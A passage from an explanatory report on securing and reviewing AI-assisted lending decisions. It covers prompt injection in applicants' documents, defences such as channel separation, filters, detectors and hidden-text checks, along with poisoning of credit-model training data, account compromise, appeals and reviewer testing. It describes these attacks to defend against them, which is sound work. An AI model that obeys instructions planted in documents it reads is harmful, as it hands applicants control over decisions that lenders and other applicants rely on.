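The example lender would face 100 attempts a month if 1% of its applicants tried an injection. At the benchmark's average rates, about seven would succeed without marking and two with it. Taktile estimates a much larger problem, in which injections change the decision on 1% of all applications and a lender with 50,000 applications a year, averaging $250,000 each, loses $8 million to $20 million. At the average rate without marking, about 15% of applicants would have to attempt an injection to change that many decisions, which seems unlikely. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks,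 whereas a real attacker can revise a document and apply again. Models newer than those in the June test may also perform differently.

### Keeping applicants' text separate from instructions

Limiting what an applicant's text can affect works better than only searching it for attacks. In tests on synthetic résumés, *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) found that keeping the applicant's text in a separate channel from the model's instructions stopped every attack. A full set of filters without this separation left 16.7% of attacks effective. A lender could go further by having one model extract only the employer, income and dates from a payslip, and having a separate program that never receives the document make the credit decision.

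Filters can still reduce the risk. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to remove suspicious instructions from outside text. Across several benchmarks, the filter cut the success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2% and made the main model about 1% less useful. The researchers concede that the most advanced attackers can defeat all existing defences.

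Ready-made prompt-injection detectors may be useless on a lender's documents. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven of them on legal contracts. The worst wrongly flagged 92% of 683 clean commercial contracts, while others rarely flagged anything, even the attacks. Ordinary language models did better when asked to look for injections. A cheap model followed by a stronger one caught 90% of attacks of the main type and raised no false alarms. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob work for Ivo AI and tested contracts, not loan files. But business loan files also contain contracts and guarantees full of legitimate instructions, so a lender should measure false alarms on its own clean documents before buying a detector.

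Another control compares the text the model received with what a person sees. Software makes an image of each page, reads the words in the image and checks them against the model's text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) tested a version of this on 3,402 documents, including CVs and academic papers, and reported a false alarm rate of about 0.092%. If the example lender's applicants each upload five documents, that rate would produce about 46 false alarms a month, few enough for a person to check.

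PhantomLint makes the comparison only for passages that resemble instructions to a language model, so it might miss the hidden facts that were common in the résumés. A lender should therefore compare whole pages, as one of the two detectors by Zhang and colleagues does. The lender should send a mismatch to a fraud analyst rather than refuse the application automatically, because the applicant may not know about it.

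### Probing the cutoff and corrupting the data

Someone who wants to find the cutoff can submit many similar applications and compare the results. Each one looks ordinary to a reviewer, so the lender has to rely on the software that searches for links between applications. The lender can also limit the number of applications from one source and avoid revealing exact scores, but American law requires it to give specific reasons for a refusal. Honest people also reapply. The nurse might submit a second application after noticing that she had entered last year's income. After a second or third attempt, the lender should therefore ask for income data from the employer's payroll provider rather than refuse automatically. Knowing the cutoff is then less useful, because the applicant can no longer choose the income figure.

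If false records in the training data make risky borrowers look safe, the next version of the credit model will give similar applicants better scores. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that shift credit or fraud models gradually over repeated retraining. An experienced underwriter might notice that a familiar type of bad application has started to get through, but only if the system still refers some of those applications for review.

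The lender can find the change more reliably by running the old and new models on the same set of past applications, stored where the retraining team can't edit them. Suppose the old model gives 2,000 past applications an average risk of 9%, and the new model lowers the risk for 40 applicants who claimed the same employer from 15% to 4%. If nothing else changes, the average falls by only about 0.2 percentage points, which a manager could easily overlook. A list of the largest individual changes would show all 40, and someone should explain them before the new model goes live. Lenders whose models don't learn after deployment, like the 13 European banks described earlier, can run this check each time they update the model. They should also keep an older version for comparison in case the corruption began before the last update.

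### Suppliers, staff accounts and faked requests

If an intruder alters a credit bureau's data, the credit report can still look normal to the reviewer. The lender is more likely to notice the tampering if it tracks each supplier's overall results. For example, if an identity-checking company usually confirms 92% of applicants and suddenly confirms 99.5%, the lender should have another company recheck a sample of them. The lender should also be able to disconnect one supplier without stopping all lending.

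Suppliers' software often logs in to the lender's systems automatically. The FBI's public notice about AI-driven attacks, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. A stolen credential then expires quickly and gives the thief less access.

A stolen staff account is hard to detect because the records show an authorised employee at work. The employee is the best person to notice, since only they know which decisions they made. The lender could send each reviewer a daily list of the overrides, cleared flags and payout changes in their name. A reviewer at the example lender handles about 12 cases a day, so reading the list would take only a minute or two. Only accounts that cannot review or approve loans should have permission to change a cutoff.

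Attackers can also deceive a reviewer into acting for them, for instance by imitating a manager who wants a payment released. The earlier research on voice clones shows that recognising the manager's voice is little protection. The request itself is a better clue, especially if it involves skipping a check, acting immediately or telling nobody. The reviewer should end the conversation and call the manager on the number in the company directory. Managers have to support this even when the request turns out to be real, because a reviewer who gets into trouble for calling back probably won't do it again.

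### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Several consumer credit companies have disclosed large thefts of data. The American credit bureau TransUnion reported in August 2025 that intruders had obtained data on more than 4.4 million people through an outside company's application. Later that year 700Credit, which supplies credit reports to car dealers, reported that a breach through a business partner had affected more than five million people. The online lender Prosper disclosed a breach in September 2025, and the tracking site Have I Been Pwned counted 17.6 million email addresses in the stolen data. In February 2026 the home-equity lender Figure confirmed that attackers had deceived an employee and stolen files.

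These disclosures concern stolen data rather than altered loan decisions. But the thefts make review harder, because an impostor with a stolen file can correctly answer questions about the victim's address, date of birth and past loans.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC published its account of them, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. Attackers used software built for security testing together with cheap AI models, which made them faster and more persistent. The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness and said that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

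The rise in attacks was recent. At the start of November, officials had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws that AI was helping to uncover (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

In its notice of 5 December, the FBI described AI-driven campaigns around the world since at least October that automated every stage from finding a target to stealing data. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

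None of these warnings is specific to lenders. The NCSC refers to "multiple sectors", and Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, points out that the FBI names no victims, so a lender can't use the warnings to estimate its own chance of an attack. It should still follow the advice, which the FBI addresses particularly to organisations with self-service portals, cloud systems and connections to suppliers. Most online lenders have all three.

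### Limiting what an intruder can do

The FBI says that internal systems that read untrusted outside information must be unable to make payments, modify records or change settings without human validation. Under this rule, a lender's language model that reads bank statements should be unable to release a loan or change a cutoff. A strict reading of the rule also covers a model that enters an applicant's income into the lender's records. Checking that entry for two minutes on each of the 10,000 monthly applications would take about 333 hours a month, the work of nearly three of the example lender's reviewers. The lender could reduce this work by storing the extracted figure as a proposal and having a person confirm it only if the loan is about to be approved.

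The same concern applies to more capable AI agents. Security agencies from five countries, including the UK and the US, warn that agents may have too much access, and that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

Changing a cutoff should require two people with separate accounts. The second person needs to see the old value, the new value and a forecast of the effect, such as "automatic approvals rise from 55% to 77%". They should also confirm the reason with the first person directly, in case an intruder made the request.

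The lender should recalculate decisions on a separate system that has its own copies of the model and approved cutoffs. If the second system copied its settings from the first, it would also copy any changes an attacker had made. Applying the approved cutoffs to stored scores takes so little computation that the lender can do it for every application. Sampling is better suited to the slower check, in which staff start again from the original documents.

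Some responses to an attack have to happen before anyone arrives at work. The FBI recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and that staff review these actions afterwards. Martin says the NCSC's David Chismon has warned that AI-powered autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. A fixed rule that holds payments after an unexplained change is much simpler than an autonomous defence, and a mistaken hold does little harm. At the example lender, an hour's unnecessary hold would delay about eight automatically approved loans.

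If the automated system stops for longer, people have to take over. The example lender's six reviewers together have about 36 hours a day for cases, enough for 72 half-hour credit reviews, but about 333 applications arrive daily. After three days, the lender would have decided 216 of about 1,000 applications, leaving about 784 applicants waiting. It should decide in advance who goes first, such as people who need the money urgently, and tell the rest about the delay.

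The lender also has to test the manual process. On a quiet morning, staff could switch off automatic approvals and try to process ten applications by hand. They might find that the payslips are available only through the system they just switched off, or that nobody on duty has authority to send a payment. The manual process must include fraud checks, or an attacker could profit by forcing the lender to use it.

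### An altered cutoff over a weekend

In this invented incident, the example lender lets a single account change its limit for automatic approval. At 6 pm on Friday, an intruder uses a manager's stolen account to raise the limit from a 5% risk of default to 20%. The intruder restores it at 7 am on Monday, before staff arrive, so the current setting looks correct. The lender receives 800 applications over the weekend.

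| Result | Normal weekend | This weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 440 | 614 |
| Refused automatically | 240 | 140 |
| Referred for a fraud flag | 46 | 46 |
| Referred for a credit review | 74 | 0 |

The head of underwriting notices the problem on Monday morning because the queue contains no credit cases. Approvals have also risen, but a busy weekend or an advertising campaign could explain some of the rise. An automatic alert could have found the problem on Friday night. The lender normally expects about seven credit referrals in six hours, and if they arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of receiving none is less than one in 1,000. Fewer people apply at night, so the alert should use figures from the same hours on earlier weekends.

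A smaller change would be harder to spot this way. Suppose the intruder had raised the limit only to 6%, moving 15 applicants from credit review to automatic approval. The reviewers would have found 59 credit cases instead of 74, a difference that could be due to chance. If the separate system recalculated a random 100 of the 455 automatic approvals, it would still have about a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 15.

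In the incident, the head of underwriting tells the security team, which blocks the stolen account and saves the system's records. The lender stops automatic approvals and payments. A risk manager then recalculates all 800 decisions with the approved cutoffs. The change log gives Friday at 6 pm as the start, but the intruder could have edited the log. The manager therefore also recalculates earlier decisions until no more mismatches appear.

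This work divides the 614 automatic approvals into three groups:

- **Would have been refused (100 loans).** Fraud analysts examine these first, because the intruder probably changed the cutoff to get some of them approved. They check for links between the applications before opening individual files.
- **Would have gone to credit review (74 loans).** Underwriters give these the 30-minute review they missed.
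- **Would have been approved anyway (440 loans).** Staff check for altered payout accounts and release the payments that pass.

Reviewing the first two groups takes about 70 hours, or two days for the whole team, if each loan in the first group takes 20 minutes. The order matters because fraud is likely to cost much more than the extra credit risk. If the 100 applicants who should have been refused were all honest and had an average default risk of 16%, the lender would expect to lose about $30,000 on them. If 20 of them were fraudsters who repaid nothing on their $10,000 loans, the lender would lose $200,000 on those 20 alone.

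A payout limit can reduce the loss, but it needs to target the loans that should not have been approved automatically. If the lender capped weekend payments at $5 million, it would pay the first 500 loans before the cap took effect. If good and bad approvals were evenly mixed, the cap would hold back only about 32 of the 174 bad ones. A payment system that checked loans against its own copy of the approved cutoff would hold all 174.

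Most of the 174 borrowers probably applied honestly and had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the lender should take legal advice before trying to cancel a loan it has already paid out. Once analysts have removed the fraudulent loans, the lender should track how the rest perform, because it rarely gets evidence of whether people it normally refuses would repay.

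## Reconsidering a refusal or fraud flag when the applicant objects

An applicant who objects can point out mistakes that both the model and the first reviewer missed, such as attributing to the applicant a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. This only works if the applicant knows what to challenge and someone other than the first reviewer looks at the evidence.

### From notice to outside complaint

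The details vary between laws and lenders, but a full procedure has six steps:

1. The lender tells the applicant about the refusal and gives reasons. American lenders generally have 30 days from receiving a completed application. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the state's new act adds a plain-language description of the system's role, due within 30 days of an adverse decision.
2. The applicant asks for the personal data behind the decision. Lenders in the EU and the UK normally have a month to supply it.
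3. The applicant asks the lender, or the credit bureau that supplied the data, to correct any errors.
4. Someone who didn't make the first decision makes a new one, using the corrected data and anything the applicant has added.
5. The lender replies with the outcome and its reasons. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* allows one month, or up to three in some circumstances, and recommends that applicants put spoken requests in writing.
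6. An applicant who is still dissatisfied complains to a regulator or an ombudsman, or goes to court. Colorado's act gives applicants no new right to sue, so they depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

Small businesses often have a separate appeal route. Bank of Ireland's *Business Credit Appeals Process* gives them 21 working days to appeal. Two independent reviewers consider the case, and the bank normally replies within 15 working days. Under Ireland's *Credit Review Act 2026*, the borrower can then ask the state's Credit Review Service to examine the refusal, usually within 30 days of receiving it.

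### What the reasons must contain

Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. "Your score was too low" and "you did not meet our internal standards" aren't enough. The stated reasons must also be the real ones, even if they aren't on the lender's list of standard reasons.

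Even an accurate reason for a refusal can be too vague to help the applicant challenge it. An applicant who earns $900 a week can't tell from "income too low for the amount requested" that the lender recorded $900 a month. EU law requires lenders to give more detail about automated decisions when applicants ask for it.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained how much detail a company must give about an automated decision, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending only the algorithm doesn't meet this standard, because most people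 couldn't understand it. The Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could write, for example, "We recorded your income as $900 a month. At $2,500 a month, a person would have reviewed your application."

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A credit bureau that withholds its weights, as SCHUFA did, therefore no longer makes the final decision on whether they are secret.

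In 2025, Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain its decisions. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's automated system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately answer when they asked why. The regulator's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, adds that the replies were too general for customers to understand the decisions. A company must explain its criteria when it collects the data and, on request, the factors that decided the particular case.

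The regulator reduced the fine because the company cooperated, and the company accepted it. Together, the company and the regulator worked out wording that makes refusals understandable while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. This is good evidence that a lender can give useful reasons without publishing its model. Before the Hamburg case, Berlin's regulator had fined a bank €300,000 over an unexplained credit card refusal (IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*).

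### Making the second decision

Suppose the example lender refuses the applicant whose weekly pay it recorded as monthly. A second reviewer who starts with the record and the first reviewer's note, "income far too low", will probably agree, because $900 a month is too low for the loan. A reviewer who starts with the payslip should see immediately that the $900 is weekly pay.

The second reviewer should therefore read the documents first and then the score, as in a first review, and see the first reviewer's conclusion last. Using different staff doesn't guarantee this order. Ulster Bank's *How to appeal a business lending decision* describes an appeals team that takes no part in the original decision and reviews both the applicant's information and how the bank reached its decision. Its members could still read the bank's reasoning first.

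After correcting an error, the lender should run the model again so that the reviewer doesn't have to guess how much the error mattered. It should use the same version of the model, so that any change in the score comes from the correction. Pay of $900 a week is $3,900 a month, and with that figure the applicant's estimated risk might fall from 18% to 6%. The system would have referred an applicant with that risk to an underwriter, so an underwriter should now decide. If the lender still refuses the loan, it needs to give new reasons.

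The lender also has to correct the error at its source. If a credit bureau supplied the wrong figure, the applicant's next lender will receive it too.

### How often objections succeed

No regulator, ombudsman or lender appears to publish the share of automated personal-loan refusals that applicants overturn. The closest figures come from small-business lending.

British banks set up an appeals scheme in 2011, overseen by an independent reviewer, Russel Griggs. City A.M.'s *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned* reports that almost 40% of appeals succeeded in the first year and 20.8% in the first nine months of 2014. Griggs attributed the fall to more thorough decisions by the banks. But appeals rose from 2,177 in the first year to 2,810 in those nine months, so the number that succeeded fell only from about 870 to an annual rate of about 780. Much of the drop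 in the success rate came from additional appeals that failed.

The success rate is higher in Ireland. The Department of Finance's *Tánaiste publishes SME Credit Demand Survey for 2025* reports that the Credit Review Service has supported almost 60% of the businesses and farms that appealed.

A high reversal rate can be a good or a bad sign. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2014), a British MP quoted a colleague who saw the 40% rate as proof that the appeals process worked. The MP replied that in another system the same rate would suggest something was wrong with the first decisions. Applicants with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, so a lender can't assume that 40% or 60% of its unchallenged refusals are wrong.

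Figures on fraud disputes are even scarcer. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms, upheld 26% of cases in April to June 2026, but that figure covers every kind of financial product (*Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*). The ICO, the data protection regulator, refused a request for statistics on complaints about fraud markers filed with Cifas (*IC-390844-H7K1*, 2025).

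### Suspected fraud and shared markers

A fraud marker is an entry in a database that lenders and other firms share, so one lender's suspicion can affect a person's applications to the others. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that its members filed a record of more than 444,000 cases in 2025. Members need clear, relevant and rigorous evidence giving reasonable grounds to believe someone committed or attempted fraud, but they don't have to prove it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5951161* explains that they also don't have to tell the person about the marker, which stays for six years.

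Lenders have good reasons to disclose little. If a lender tells a forger that the spacing on a bank statement looked wrong, the forger can correct it next time. Some disclosures are also illegal. An American bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and in the UK it can be a crime to reveal a money-laundering report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. These rules protect the report itself, so a lender can usually still ask an ordinary question about a payslip.

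A lender that doesn't ask an applicant about conflicting information may miss an innocent explanation. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5845085*, a man had told one lender about a job he was due to start. The job fell through, and months later he told a related lender about his actual job and lower salary. The second lender withdrew its mortgage offer and filed a marker without asking him about the difference. The ombudsman ordered it to remove the marker, pay £250, and cover the extra cost of the mortgage he and his co-applicant had taken elsewhere.

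The standard of reasonable suspicion lets firms warn each other early, but it can also lead them to report people who made honest mistakes. The Hamburg regulator's annual report describes a woman who told her insurer that her animal had caused damage. An expert found that temperature changes had caused it, and the insurer reported her to a shared industry database. The regulator and a court accepted the entry because she had presented an assumption as a fact, although nobody had shown that she meant to deceive.

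Cifas tells its members to treat a fraud marker as a reason for further checks, not for automatic refusal. This would limit the harm if everyone followed it, but the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* warns that a mistaken marker can leave people without a mortgage or a bank account. In the ombudsman's *DRN-6056923*, an employer cited a marker when it withdrew a conditional job offer, though the applicant's credit report also showed several defaults.

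A lender should therefore require stronger evidence for a marker than for a refusal. The example lender's analysts stop 56 frauds a month. Most flags fall on honest applicants, and if analysts wrongly confirmed one in ten of those flags, they would also suspect about 50 honest people. If the lender filed a marker for every confirmed flag, it would report almost as many honest people as fraudsters.

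### Independent review with limited disclosure

One compromise is to show all the evidence to an independent reviewer and only the general concern to the applicant. The Court of Justice chose a similar solution for trade secrets. The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5946650* shows how this can work for fraud. Santander had filed a false-identity marker against a man because details in his loan application matched those in fraudulent applications elsewhere. The ombudsman examined this evidence but couldn't share the specifics with him. She found that the bank had reason for concern but relied on other firms' information without investigating whether his own application was genuine. She ordered it to remove the marker and pay him £200.

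The applicant still can't answer evidence they haven't seen, so the reviewer has to look for innocent explanations on their behalf. The reviewer also needs proper records. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6094320*, Virgin Money checked a bank statement in 2024 and found it had been altered, then checked an identical copy in 2025 and found it genuine. The bank had kept no record of the first check, so nobody could work out what had gone wrong. A lender should keep its evidence for at least as long as the fraud marker lasts.

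Independent review can also leave a fraud marker in place when the facts seem to favour the applicant. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6116743*, later evidence supported the income a self-employed man had declared. The ombudsman kept the marker because the lender could not verify the income at the time and the man's tax document was not in the expected format. A record obtained directly from the tax authority would have been a better test.

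To challenge a Cifas marker in the UK, a person first asks Cifas for the data it holds on them, which is free, and then complains to the firm that filed the marker. If the firm's final reply doesn't resolve the dispute, Cifas will review the case itself. The person can also go to the ombudsman.

### A payslip that didn't match the bank statement

In this invented case, a care worker applies to the example lender for $10,000. His September payslip shows take-home pay of $2,640, but his bank statement, which ends on 30 September, shows only $1,800 from his employer. The fraud screen flags the difference. An analyst concludes that he forged the payslip. The lender refuses the loan and files a fraud marker with a shared database.

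The lender tells the care worker that it couldn't reconcile his payslip with his bank statement. This gives a forger little help, since anyone who supplied both documents could compare them. It doesn't reveal the software's other checks or any information from other lenders. He asks for his data, sees a monthly income of $1,800, and explains that his employer is a small agency that often pays wages in two parts.

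A second fraud analyst reads the explanation and the documents before reading the first analyst's note. With the applicant's consent, the analyst gets the October statement directly from the bank and finds the missing $840, paid on 5 October. The analyst calls the agency on the number listed in a public register, and the agency confirms the payment dates. Earlier months show the same pattern, and tax records match the payslips.

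The lender corrects the income to $2,640 and reruns the credit model. The applicant's estimated risk falls from 14% to 8%, so an underwriter reviews the loan as usual. The lender withdraws the fraud marker whether or not it approves the loan, because the suspicion of forgery was wrong. It also tells him in writing that it has done so, in case another firm asks.

The first analyst should have asked about the difference before filing the marker. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3654895* cites Cifas guidance that a failure to verify income should lead to further enquiries and doesn't justify a marker by itself.

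Irregular pay isn't always innocent, however. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-2241091*, a mortgage applicant also said that her small employer paid on different dates. But her tax records did not match one payslip, and she had transferred a large part of one month's pay to the employer's director a few days after receiving it. She gave two different explanations for the transfer. The ombudsman let the marker stand even though the lender had never contacted the employer. A call to the employer might not have settled the matter anyway, because the director could have been involved.

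### Applicants who never object

Review on request helps only applicants who ask for it. Suppose 150 of the example lender's 3,000 automatic refusals each month are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants objects and the second reviewer gets every case right, the lender corrects 15 mistakes and leaves 135 uncorrected.

Many borrowers don't know that they can appeal. In ISME's *Q2 2025 Bank Watch Report* (2026), a survey by an Irish small-business association, 41% of businesses knew about their banks' appeals procedures. The next two results, in ISME's *Q4 2025 Bank Watch Report* (2026), were 64% and 29%, and such large swings suggest that few businesses answered. The UK's appeals scheme had taken about 8,000 cases when the Law Society of Scotland's *Loosening the purse strings* reported that Griggs and the government thought too few businesses had heard of it. Someone refused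 a credit card may be even less likely to appeal, because they have less money at stake and no accountant to help.

Fraud markers are even harder to challenge because people often discover they have one only after other lenders reject them. The Financial Ombudsman Service hears from thousands of people unhappy about Cifas markers, but these complaints don't show how many others have a mistaken marker without knowing it. A lender can reduce the problem by telling people when it files a marker, unless the law or an investigation prevents it from doing so.

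A lender can also use successful objections to find similar mistakes. If software recorded one applicant's weekly pay as monthly, staff can search past refusals for recorded incomes far below the wages shown in bank statements. They can then correct those records and reconsider the applications without waiting for anyone to complain.

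## Testing whether the review works

Objections reveal only the mistakes that applicants notice and challenge, so a lender needs its own way to find out how many errors its reviewers miss. The usual measure, the override rate, is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the automated decision, and it is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether the review works. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 refusals and overrides 20, or 2%. If the model wrongly refused 25 of these applicants and all 20 overrides were right, the reviewer caught 80% of the errors. If the model wrongly refused 150 and only 15 overrides were right, the reviewer caught 10%. A high override rate doesn't show that the review works either, since people can override a model too often, as in the European discrimination experiment.

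The rate is still useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 8% to 2% in a month when neither the model nor the applicants changed, a manager should find out why. But to learn whether reviewers are right, the lender needs cases whose correct answer it already knows or can discover later.

### Seeded cases

The quickest test is to place test cases in the reviewers' normal queue. The lender can make these from old files with confirmed answers by changing the names and other details. Some should contain a known problem, such as a forged payslip or weekly pay that the system recorded as monthly. The lender should also include good applications, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

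The test cases should arrive at ordinary times, including busy hours, and look like any other file. If analysts normally phone employers, someone has to answer the call as the invented employer. The software must remove each case before it can trigger a payment, a search at a credit bureau or a fraud marker. The lender should decide in advance how to score a reviewer who passes a doubtful file to a colleague, because that reviewer has neither caught the error nor missed it.

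Reviewing 200 seeded fraud cases at 20 minutes each takes an analyst about 67 hours. Spread over a year, the test comes to about 17 cases a month. A smaller test takes less time but is much less precise. If an analyst catches 60 of 100 seeded frauds, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69%. If the analyst catches 12 of 20, it could be from 39% to 78%, which is too wide a range for judging an individual. The lender should pool results across the team before it compares individuals.

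Seeded cases also tend to overstate how well reviewers catch fraud. A lender builds them from frauds it has discovered, so they can't show how reviewers would handle a forgery that nobody has recognised. People miss more fraud when it is rare, so if half the test cases are fraudulent, reviewers may come to expect fraud and catch more than they would in normal work. Mixing a few seeded cases into a large normal queue reduces this second problem.

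The test deceives employees, so the lender should tell them that some cases are seeded, but not which ones. It should use the first results to fix the process rather than to discipline reviewers, who would otherwise spend their effort spotting the tests.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides a real case without seeing the first decision. If the example lender did this for 150 of its 1,500 monthly referrals, it would need about 65 hours a month.

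The result can mislead because people often agree by chance. Two analysts who each confirmed 15% of fraud flags at random would agree on about 75% of them, so 80% agreement would be poor. High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since the same convincing fake payslip could fool both. The test is better at showing how much an applicant's result depends on who reviews the file. When the two disagree, a senior reviewer should settle the case and correct the applicant's original decision if it was wrong.

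### Random assignment to review

Comparing reviewed loans with unreviewed ones is misleading because the system sends reviewers the harder cases. The lender can avoid this by randomly assigning applications within the referral band to either human review or an automated decision. It can then compare the two groups' profit per application, subtracting the cost of review and treating a refusal as zero profit.

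A small gain is almost impossible to detect this way. In the earlier illustration, reviewing applicants with the nurse's 7% risk of default gained the lender about $19 each. But each application can bring a $600 profit if the borrower repays or a $5,000 loss if they default, so the lender would need about 75,000 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $19 difference. At 925 credit referrals a month, that would take more than 13 years. Detecting a $100 difference would take about 2,750 applications in each group, or six months of referrals, plus the time it takes to see whether borrowers repay.

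The lender must not withhold review from applicants who have a legal right to it or have asked for it. To test fraud review, the lender can use the random sample of automatic approvals described earlier, which adds reviews without withholding any.

### Repayment and small random approvals

Comparing actual with predicted defaults, suggested earlier for reviewers' pay, is also a useful way to test overrides that led to a loan. Suppose reviewers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused, each with an estimated 15% risk of default. If the reviewers' judgment added nothing to the model's estimates, about 30 would default, and chance alone would usually give between 20 and 40. If only 18 default, the reviewers probably chose well. The lender can check missed payments after six months for an early indication, but this won't identify borrowers who get into trouble later.

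To learn whether its refusals were right, the lender has to approve a few refused applicants at random. If the example lender approved 30 refused applicants a month, each with an estimated 15% risk of default, it would expect to lose $240 on each $10,000 loan, or $7,200 a month. Lending $2,000 instead would reduce the monthly loss to about $1,440, if profits and losses shrink in proportion to loan size. After a year the lender would have made 360 of these loans, and about 54 would default if the model's estimate is right. If only 35 defaulted, that would be strong evidence that the model overstates the risk.

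The lender can test its reviewers at the same time. If a reviewer records a decision on each of these applications before the random approval goes through, the lender later finds out which refusals would have been mistakes.

A loan that goes wrong can harm the borrower more than the lender, so the lender should exclude from the test anyone whose documents show that they couldn't afford the repayments. It should also exclude anyone suspected of fraud. Two similar applicants will get different decisions by chance, but without the test the lender would have refused both.

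### Separating ability from willingness to object

An analyst who starts to catch fewer frauds may have become worse at recognising them, or may now demand more evidence before objecting. The remedies are different, and signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish signals from noise, gives a way to tell which has happened. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it to score how well people check AI-assisted work. It has two measures:

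d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the reviewer's ability to tell bad cases from good ones, and is zero for someone who guesses. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the averages of the two kinds of case, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer requires before objecting, and is higher for someone who rarely objects.

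Suppose one of the example lender's analysts judges 100 seeded frauds and 100 honest applications under each of two workloads.

| Workload | Frauds caught | Honest applicants wrongly suspected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Time pressure | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |

Under the normal workload, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Under time pressure, the analyst mainly became less willing to object. If only the criterion, c, had changed and d′ had stayed at 1.53, the analyst would have caught 43% of the frauds, so the change in criterion accounts for about 17 of the 20 percentage points lost. The small fall in d′ could easily be chance, because its margin of error is about 0.64 with this many cases. The rise of 0.44 in c is larger than its margin of error of 0.32.

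The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to the number caught and one to the total, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

#### How willing a reviewer should be

The right criterion depends on how common bad cases are and what each mistake costs. If correct decisions carry no extra value, the analyst should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest applicant, where

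β = (honest cases / fraudulent cases) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The example lender's screen flags 495 honest applications and 80 fraudulent ones. If a wrongful refusal costs the lender $600 and a missed fraud $10,000, β is 0.37, and the analyst should object even when the evidence points slightly towards honesty. With a d′ of 1.53, the analyst would then catch 92% of the frauds and refuse 45% of the honest applicants. The lender's monthly losses would fall from about $350,000 to $197,000, but it would wrongly refuse about 223 honest people instead of 50. The analyst's present criterion is best only if a wrongful refusal costs about $3,600. A lender that counts the harm to applicants might well choose that figure, but it should do so deliberately.

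Analysts need a different criterion for unflagged applications. Among these, there are about 470 honest applications for each fraudulent one, compared with about six among those the screen flags, so an analyst needs evidence about 76 times as strong to suspect an unflagged applicant as to suspect a flagged one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes more generally that the best reviewer uses two criteria, depending on whether the system raised an alert. An analyst who agrees with the screen more often than not may therefore be using it properly, which is another reason not to treat agreement as proof of automation bias.

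Measuring only accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine possible answers. People performed about equally well with both. Those who examined possible answers required about as much evidence as people working without AI, but recommendations changed how much people required. A lender that changes its screen design should compare false alarms and missed errors separately between the old and new designs, even if the share of correct decisions stays the same.

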